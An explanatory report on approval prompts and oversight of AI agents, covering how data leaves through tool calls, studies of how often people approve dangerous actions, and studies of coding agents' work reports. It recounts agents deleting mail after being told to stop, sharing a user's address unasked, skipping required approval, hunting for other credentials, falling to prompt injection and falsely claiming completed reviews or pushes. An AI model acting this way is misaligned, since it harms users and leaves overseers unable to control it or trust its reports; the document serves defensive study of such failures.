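# User confirmation as a security control for AI agents, and how to verify what they send

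## How approval prompts work and how agents send data out

User confirmation is a security control in which software stops an AI agent and asks a person for approval before the agent sends a message, publishes a file or spends money. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as a mail client or a command line. A chatbot that only writes text does little harm until somebody acts on its answer, but an agent's mistakes take effect directly, and a sent email can't be recalled. Most makers of agents therefore build in some form of confirmation. Muse, Meta's personal agent, shows users what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026).

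How much protection this gives depends on where in the software the stop sits, and on what the person sees there.

### From request to effect

A language model cannot send an email by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application that hosts the model passes it the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, such as the recipient, text, file or amount. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which either makes another call or finishes with an answer.

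An approval gate is software that holds a model's tool call until a reviewer, either a person or a second model, allows the application to execute it. If the reviewer refuses, the tool does not run.

Only the party that runs a tool can pause a call to it for approval. Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search and web fetch. The developer's application usually learns of a fetch after it has happened, so an approval prompt there would come too late to stop it.

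Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show the user a call's inputs before sending the call to the tool's server, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Because these are only recommendations, each application decides how, or whether, to ask the user for approval.

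### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her mailbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. She told it to do nothing until she said so, but it began deleting her mail in bulk.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about it and describes a screenshot of four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening. She first asked what the agent was doing and ended by ordering it, in capital letters, to stop. The agent kept running delete commands. Yue could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She explained that the instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room,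 which engineers call compaction, and her instruction was lost. She called it a "rookie mistake", Ahmed (2026) reported for Fortune in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

Yue saw the commands as they ran, but no approval screen appeared. Her rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, so only the model's compliance protected the mailbox. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) also takes the incident to show that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A gate in the application would have held each deletion for Yue's approval, whether or not the model still had the instruction. It would also have asked her about every deletion, and that burden has shaped how commercial agents ask for approval.

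### How current agents ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, University of Washington researchers Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and compared them with 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from research papers. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account, asked them to draft and send mail under each available setting, and then withdrew the access to check whether it had ended.

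Four of the five agents asked the user to approve individual actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a setting, off by default, that let users delegate approvals to a reviewing model.

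The Claude chatbot offered three permission settings: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected for creating drafts, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Nothing leaked, because a draft stays in the mailbox. But a user who trusted the label would have thought that Claude always had to ask, when the model was in fact deciding whether to.

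Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to make users choose between frequent prompts and automated review they can neither see nor control. None of the 21 research proposals fully combined low user effort, formally grounded rules and enforcement by predictable code, and only six clearly let users change a permission after granting it. The tests of the commercial agents were walkthroughs of closed products, so they show that these things happened but give little evidence of how often.

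Since then, makers have moved toward fewer prompts. ChatGPT's permission options for connected apps now range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", with "Allow low-risk actions" as the default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started in "auto mode" on most plans, with a model reviewing actions instead of the user (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Muse asks about every purchase, but users can allow other steps in advance. Meta adds a separate security agent that checks the information Muse sends out against the permissions the user has granted.

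### Why agents send the wrong thing

Harmful sending has three main causes: plain error, overreach and prompt injection. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, ran into the first two in September 2026, when he let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace sales. Muse apparently suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum for one item, an error that Meta acknowledged. It overreached in selling a keyboard, when it accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, after the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message that Robb was there. Robb learned of this only afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026).

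The keyboard sale is a case of overreach, meaning that the agent took an action the user did not ask for and no attacker was involved. The case is not clear-cut, because a pickup needs an address and Robb had granted an "always allow" permission on a profile that contained the address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him.

An agent's overreach is hard to spot because it resembles good work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching for other credentials. In another, an agent prepared a command to share a script for debugging on GitHub Gist, a service for posting code snippets. The user might have considered the script confidential.

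In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Krebs on Security (2026) cites Willison's rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An ordinary email assistant meets all three conditions because it can read its user's private mail, anyone can write to that user, and it can send messages.

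Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model pursuing its own goal, but wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time. The gate should block the action whatever the cause, but the cause determines what the reviewer needs to check. A wrong price is visible in the tool call itself. To spot overreach, the reviewer must compare the call with the original request. To spot an injection, the reviewer must be able to tell which source led the agent to make the call.

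### The ways data leaves

Outbound content is everything that leaves the user's control through any action, not only pressing a send button. It includes attachments, hidden parts of files and data inside web addresses.

| Route | What goes out | Does a prompt normally appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit send (mail, chat message, web form) | Text, recipients, attachments | Yes, unless the user has granted a standing permission |
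| Shared or published file | The whole file, hidden parts included | Usually, though for a coding agent the prompt may show only a command |
| Code push (uploading changes to a shared code store) | Every saved change, along with any password left in the code | Depends on the destination and the settings |
| Payment | Amount, payee, reference, delivery address | Yes, often every time |
| Fetched web address | The address and any data written into it | Often not, because it looks like reading |
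| Image or link preview that loads by itself | The address and any data written into it | No |

What an agent may do without approval depends on its settings. By default, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code lets an agent push code to the branch it is working on, a separate line of development, but the reviewing model blocks pushes directly to the main branch.

The last two routes, web fetches and images, are the least intuitive. A web address can contain any text, and requesting a page sends the address's path and query to whoever runs the site, so an agent can send data out while appearing to look something up. Auto mode accounts for this by sending web fetches to the reviewing model, although it lets an agent read local files without review. Image requests are harder to catch because the chat program may request an image just to display an answer that contains it. The model makes no tool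 call at that point, so an approval gate has nothing to hold. An egress check, which examines outbound content or its destination at the point where it leaves, can stop the request.

Agents also send data out when they call outside tools, even tools that only look something up. Searching another company's database reveals the search terms to that company, which is one reason to show users a tool's inputs as well as its results.

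### Five levels of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely what the reviewer sees matches what the software will send or execute. It has roughly five levels, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. A user at a joinery firm tells an assistant to send a client, Harlow Kitchens, the current price list. The assistant finds a workbook named "prices-2026". The first sheet, "Prices", lists what clients pay, and the second, "Costs", lists what the firm pays its suppliers. The assistant attaches the whole workbook to an email and asks to send it. No attacker is involved, the recipient is correct, and the user asked for the email.

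1. A bare question in the chat. The assistant writes, "Shall I send it?" The user learns that something is about to go out and nothing more. The question is also just text from the model, so there may be no gate behind it.

2. The agent's summary, a description of the action that the agent itself has written: "I will email the 2026 price list to Harlow Kitchens." The cost sheet is missing from the sentence because the assistant overlooked it. A summary inherits the mistakes of the model that wrote it, and after a prompt injection it may carry the attacker's wording too.

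3. The exact arguments. The screen lists the tool, the address, the subject, the text and the attachment's name. The user could now catch a wrong address. The file name gives no hint of a second sheet.

4. The full rendered content, meaning the mail and the workbook as a viewer program displays them. The user can click on the "Costs" tab and find the supplier prices. Rendering has limits of its own, however. If a colleague had hidden that sheet, an ordinary viewer would display one sheet while the file still held two.

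5. The content with its provenance, the record of which sources each piece of data came from. Beside "Prices" the screen names the sales folder, and beside "Costs" the purchasing ledger, which only managers may open. The user no longer has to recognize supplier prices by looking at them. Provenance would also reveal whether the client's address came from the user's request or from a stranger's mail.

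The protocol's advice to show tool inputs amounts to level three, so an application that followed it exactly could still let the cost sheet be sent out. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's approval card describes the app and the proposed action. That puts it at level two or three, depending on whether the description comes from the model or from the call. Even when users see the exact arguments, they must partly trust the tool's developer, who chooses its name and description. Yan points out that no central authority verifies that the name and description fully describe what the tool does.

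Higher levels take longer to review. A user can read a summary in a second, but a workbook with twenty sheets takes minutes, and a user who faces several such screens an hour will probably stop opening the tabs.

### Where an approval can fail

An approval can go wrong in what the screen shows, in what the reviewer decides, or in what the software executes afterwards.

The approval screen may leave out the harmful part, as levels one to three do with the cost sheet, or it may show false information. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, warned that an intruder who controlled an exposed OpenClaw installation could filter out messages or alter responses before the user saw them. The countermeasure is trusted rendering, in which software that the agent can't influence generates the approval screen from the actual tool call.

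A reviewer may approve a harmful action even when the harmful part is fully visible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less clear about how the agents used data behind the scenes. Two rates measure how well a reviewer, human or model, decides. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions the reviewer lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks, which is zero for a reviewer who approves everything.

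Even when a user makes a sound decision, the software may execute something other than what they approved. Suppose the joinery firm's user notices the cost sheet, deletes it and approves the mail, but a colleague restores the sheet before the mail goes out. If the approval covered only a file name, the mail will still include the costs. Binding prevents this with a technical link that makes an approval valid for one exact action and no other. The risk is greatest with a standing permission. Robb clicked "always allow" before there was a buyer, a pickup or a message with his address in it.

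## Permission prompts in Claude Code and everyday assistants: what people approve

When the screen shows a harmful action in full, how often people approve it varies widely by setting. People approved 86% of dangerous commands in one experiment and about 40% of actions nobody had asked for in another.

### One dangerous command per session

The higher figure comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before it made automated review ("auto mode") the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

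Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), a miss rate of 86.4%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
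|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what auto mode missed. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Running every command past both reviewers would have stopped 943 of them, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. A person backing up an automated reviewer might do better, since someone who sees only a few prompts a day may read them more carefully than the testers did.

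The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Such a decline is usually called habituation, meaning that people respond less and less to a signal that keeps coming and rarely matters. Habituation can explain at most part of the testers' poor performance, because even early in a session they approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Anthropic's article also does not specify whether the timing of the swapped prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful than those who saw the dangerous command early.

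The prompt contained the dangerous command itself, so an omission in an agent's summary can't explain why the testers missed it. They either did not read the command or did not recognize what it would do, and the published figures don't distinguish between the two. The article also doesn't list the commands, so it is unclear how many would have sent data out rather than, for example, deleted something.

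With over a thousand testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two points either way, so sampling error is a smaller concern than the study's source and setting. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the figures to justify a change to that product. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and a developer who could lose a real database might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw one dangerous prompt, so the study gives a rate for the group but can't show whether a minority would catch such commands reliably. The article also doesn't report the testers' false alarm rate.

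Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behavior, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Approving prompts, rejecting plans

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%.

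A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses those 5, and another 25 because she would rather the agent did things differently, approves 97%. A careless reviewer who refuses 30 prompts at random has the same approval rate, but will usually approve all 5 harmful ones. The rate depends on both the reviewer's care and how often the agent proposes something bad. To separate the two, a researcher has to plant prompts known to be bad, as the vendor did with the swapped command.

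Claude Code can also ask users to approve a plan, and they reject 39% of those plans. A general habit of clicking "yes" therefore can't explain the 97% approval rate for individual prompts. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

Another explanation is that people reject plans for reasons that have little to do with safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent works. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can first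 see a misunderstanding or a clumsy approach in the plan, whereas a prompt for a single command rarely reveals either.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The 39% is some evidence that people will engage with a request when they can judge it and care about the answer. It is weaker evidence that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan, because Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous text only in permission prompts.

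The 97% also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

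People seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. In a study of Claude Code use that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions and experienced users more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that in the same data experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. That can be a reasonable way to supervise file edits, which the user can undo, but it works badly for an email, which has already been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

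*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions go through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes all the code in the script.

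### What developers say they check

Many developers appear not to read permission requests carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

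But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. If people do what they report, much of their quick approval is sensible. A developer who quickly approves forty requests to read project files and then rejects a deletion has an approval rate of 98% and may have made no mistakes.

This strategy depends on people knowing which requests are risky, and for outbound content they may treat the riskier requests as the safer ones. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The lowest share, 21%, often did so for reading secrets and other sensitive files. The highest share, 36%, often did so for access to the internet, external APIs and connected tools, which are the routes by which a secret would leave. Many of these requests, such as web fetches,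 look like reading, which practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were most comfortable allowing.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. But developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of changes to the code, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

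These are self-reports from volunteers, and people who admit to approving without looking may just be more candid. People's sense of their own vigilance is also a poor guide to how well they check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed a check, and sometimes code with a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, in some cases after generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. An email with the wrong attachment is also a silent defect, because it sends without an error.

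### Everyday assistants and rules written in advance

Most people who want help with mail and travel will never see a shell command, so Yan tested 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The user's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

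Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied every action. In the second, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. In the third, participants wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They set each rule to allow the action, require the assistant to ask first or forbid the action.

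| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, doubtful cases to the user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

The rules blocked the least. After adjusting for the mix and order of actions, Yan found a gap of 20.1 percentage points with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan had added later recruits to the rules group, which weakens the randomization, but the original random sample gave a similar gap of 25 points.

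Most of the weakness came from the "ask" setting. Participants chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, and it prompted them about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions during the day. They approved 133 of those and refused 66. "Never" rules blocked another 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. "Ask" is less cautious than it looks because it postpones the decision to a moment when the user is busy with something else.

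A flat ban on using private data would not have blocked any legitimate action, because both private-data actions in the script were overreach. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private data, and 23 chose "ask". But they could not have known which actions would come up, and people who write rules for a real assistant can't either.

Yan's data can't establish why the rules group approved 67% of the overreach prompts it saw while the per-action group approved 40%. Selection may explain part of the difference, since participants who had forbidden a category never received its prompts, and the count therefore leaves out some of the strictest decisions. Some participants may also have relaxed because they felt they had already set the limits.

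In the automated design, the model passed all 7 overreach actions to the participants for approval, along with 3 legitimate ones. The participants approved 46% of the overreach. A more accurate model could not have prevented those approvals unless it also had the power to refuse actions.

Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. Under per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that call, per-action approval blocked about 68% of the overreach. Participants were strictest about the public post, which 79% of the per-action group refused. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the task, participants had said which kinds of action an assistant should never take. Participants in the rules group later received 56 prompts for overreach they had ruled out, and approved 24 of them.

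Per-action approval blocked 59.6% of the bad actions in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, and they tested different kinds of bad action, such as an unrequested lounge pass in Yan's and a dangerous command in Anthropic's. Fatigue can't be the whole reason, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on. Two other differences seem likely to matter. Yan's prompts described consequences in everyday words, and Yan's participants saw bad actions more often. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, or one every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers met one bad prompt in a session that could run past 50. Bad actions are presumably rare in real use, so Anthropic's test is more realistic in that respect.

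### Noticing a compromised agent, and warnings that help

In both of those experiments, the harmful action appeared on a screen with a button to refuse it. After a prompt injection, the user may get no such screen and have to notice the problem from the agent's work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on HAT-Lab, a platform that simulates work with an agent, with a mail client, documents and code. Each participant did three of nine tasks, and in every task the researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong. In one, it sent personal information from the mailbox to an outsider and then deleted the evidence. In another, it copied a note about recent heart surgery into a flight booking.

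The study's perception rate is the share of participants who answered "yes" or "unsure" when asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Its identification rate is the share who could also correctly describe what had gone wrong. Among participants who had received only a general notice at the start, perception was 8.6% and identification was 2.7%. Only 24% remembered seeing the notice.

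Designers of phones and browsers faced the same problem years earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes two studies of it. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app, and Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of a browser warning depends strongly on its design. According to the same paper, agents add a further problem because the action itself may not contain the information a user needs to judge it.

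Warning design also appeared to matter in HAT-Lab's results. A small reminder beside each of the agent's answers raised perception to 20.0%. An alert that halted the work and required a response raised perception to 25.0% and identification to 17.2%, but three in four participants still noticed nothing.

The alert helped most where checking was easy. In a cover letter task, where users could see the oddity by reading the letter, perception rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, and in a web search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. In the mailbox task, where users would have had to work out what the agent had sent and to whom, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make the risk easy to verify. That is plausible, but the evidence that easy verification matters is thin. The alert group seems to have had about 20 people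 per task, so the 15% in the mailbox task is three people.

The paper describes three groups of roughly 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another, and only the second set fits its overall perception rate of 14.1%. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, so the lower percentages probably refer to individual tasks rather than people. Because every task contained an attack, the study could not measure how often participants would suspect an honest agent. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, but a real product would have to detect suspicious output before it could show the alert.

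As a side effect, participants who saw the reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward. One IT professional who had noticed nothing wrong said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

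## Agents' summaries of their own work: what 5,851 coding sessions show

People who don't read every prompt often rely on the agent's own account of its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterward they tended to skim its change summary, take passing tests as proof that the code was right, and assume it had done what its plan said. How safe that is depends on how much of the work these accounts include.

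### Three records of one session

A coding session leaves a plan, a log and a final report. The plan is what the agent writes before it acts, as prose or a task list. The log lists each tool call and the file or command it targeted. The final report is the agent's last message to the user.

The model writes the plan and the report, so its mistakes can appear in both. The application logs each call as it runs, so the log is the only record that doesn't depend on the agent's account. The log records that a command ran, but not whether it achieved what the user wanted.

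In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these records across 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of real developers' work with coding agents, and 83% of them used Claude Code. Prose can't be compared directly with tool calls, so the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading a file, writing a file and running a command.

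### Omission and recoverability

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Recoverability measures how well a reader who has only the report can reconstruct the log. The reader in this study was a language model, which listed the types of action that the report implied. Precision is the share of listed actions that match the log, and recall is the share of the log that the list covers. The score, known as F1, combines them:

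recoverability = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent repairs a billing program in ten actions. It reads six files, edits two, runs the tests and pushes the changes to a shared repository. It then reports, "I fixed the rounding error in invoice.py and pushed the change." The two claims refer to one edit and the push, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. A reader trying to list the agent's actions from this report would name one file edit and one command. Both are correct, so precision is 1. They cover only two of the ten actions, so recall is 0.2. Recoverability is 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.33.

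Real reports did worse on both measures. Average omission was 0.906, meaning a report referred to about one action in eleven. Average recoverability was 0.202, or roughly a fifth of the log.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Even if each claim referred to a different action, omission would be 0.93, and a reader who listed four correct actions would score 0.13 for recoverability. The study also compared the whole session's log with only the last message. Sessions contained about seven agent messages on average, so users had probably read about some of the missing actions earlier. Recoverability covers only types of action, so a reader with a perfect score would know that the agent had run a command, but not what it had sent or where.

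Agents' summaries were also about as incomplete in sessions that went well as in those that went badly. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent's report resembles its plan more than its work. They took the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan and one is in the log, so the result is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

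Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median score was exactly zero, and 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log when agents had kept to the plan, and the plan when agents had abandoned most of it.

Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If every planned step appears in the log in order, any reported step that matches the plan must also match the log, so the result can't be positive. The further the agent departs from its plan, the higher the result can go. Many reports did lean toward an abandoned plan, which the measure doesn't guarantee, but the correlation probably overstates the drift. The study can't show why the drift happens. A model may anchor on the plan when it summarizes, and the researchers don't infer intent.

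The pattern is a problem for developers who treat the plan as a record of the work. A report that repeats the plan seems to confirm that the agent followed it, but agents are more likely to write such a report when they did something else.

### How many of the claims are true

The researchers could not establish how many claims were false. When simple matching rules couldn't classify a claim, they used a language model to judge whether the log supported it, then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of these 99 claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. Their verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, only a little better than chance. The researchers published the model's overall figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, but drew no conclusion from it. One claim they rejected by hand was "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." The log showed three file edits and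 a status check, but no push.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, later annotated a sample of 435 reports from the same collection by hand. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, including claims that only went further than the evidence. They don't offer 37% as the rate for the whole collection.

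They also studied reports that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In one, the agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the main repository, but the user's pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) tracked a contributor's separate copy. In another, the agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Both pushes succeeded, and in the first case 225 tests passed. The user could discover the problem only by checking the destination.

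### Which omissions matter for a decision to send

Leaving things out is not deception. A report that described all 59 actions would take about as long to read as the log. In the billing example, mentioning one of the six file reads would lower omission from 0.8 to 0.7. Mentioning the second edit would lower it by the same amount, but if that edit had put a database password into a settings file that the push then uploaded, mentioning it would also change the user's decision.

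An omission is more serious when the user has asked for the missing information. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file-review tasks and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It disclosed the gap in 19.6% of those runs, stayed silent about it in 27.5% and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

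Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether agents' reports contain the facts a supervisor needs. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and which risks remained, and had a language model answer them from different records. The model scored 52.0% when given all the agent's reports so far, 73.6% when given everything the terminal had displayed, and 92.7% when given the full record. The gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points on questions that two models, one of them the model that answered the questions, rated as relevant to supervision, which suggests that agents left out more than trivia.

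The most common problem was that reports mentioned facts without enough detail. Human annotators attributed 55% to 59% of the lost information to this. The joinery firm's assistant did the same when it named only the price list and left out the cost sheet. Xu and colleagues found that adding the supporting evidence for a fact to a report made a measurable difference to the answers, but adding only a mention of the fact did not.

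The study also included a simulation in which a model acted as the supervisor. Giving the model a fact it was missing changed its next instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact it already had. There was less evidence that the new instruction used the fact.

To decide whether to approve sending something, the user needs the exact destination and the full outgoing content, preferably with its sources. An agent can't always tell in advance which of its actions will matter to that decision. For example, opening the purchasing ledger is routine, but the user needs to know about it if the ledger's figures later end up in an attachment. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make the agent's summary false, which can mislead automated approvers as well as people.

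All these studies examined reports that agents wrote during or after the work, whereas an approval summary describes an action the agent has not yet taken. The same model writes both, so approval summaries probably have similar gaps, but the studies' percentages do not apply to them.

### Showing people the steps

If summaries leave out too much, an application can show the user each step instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

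Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once and supervised them through the ordinary trace, a running list of text descriptions, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the agent got the result wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent added only two items, but the trace listed three and the participant believed it. The agent had written the trace's text itself, although the trace looked like a log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

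The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly judged the work by the plan.

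For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
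| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
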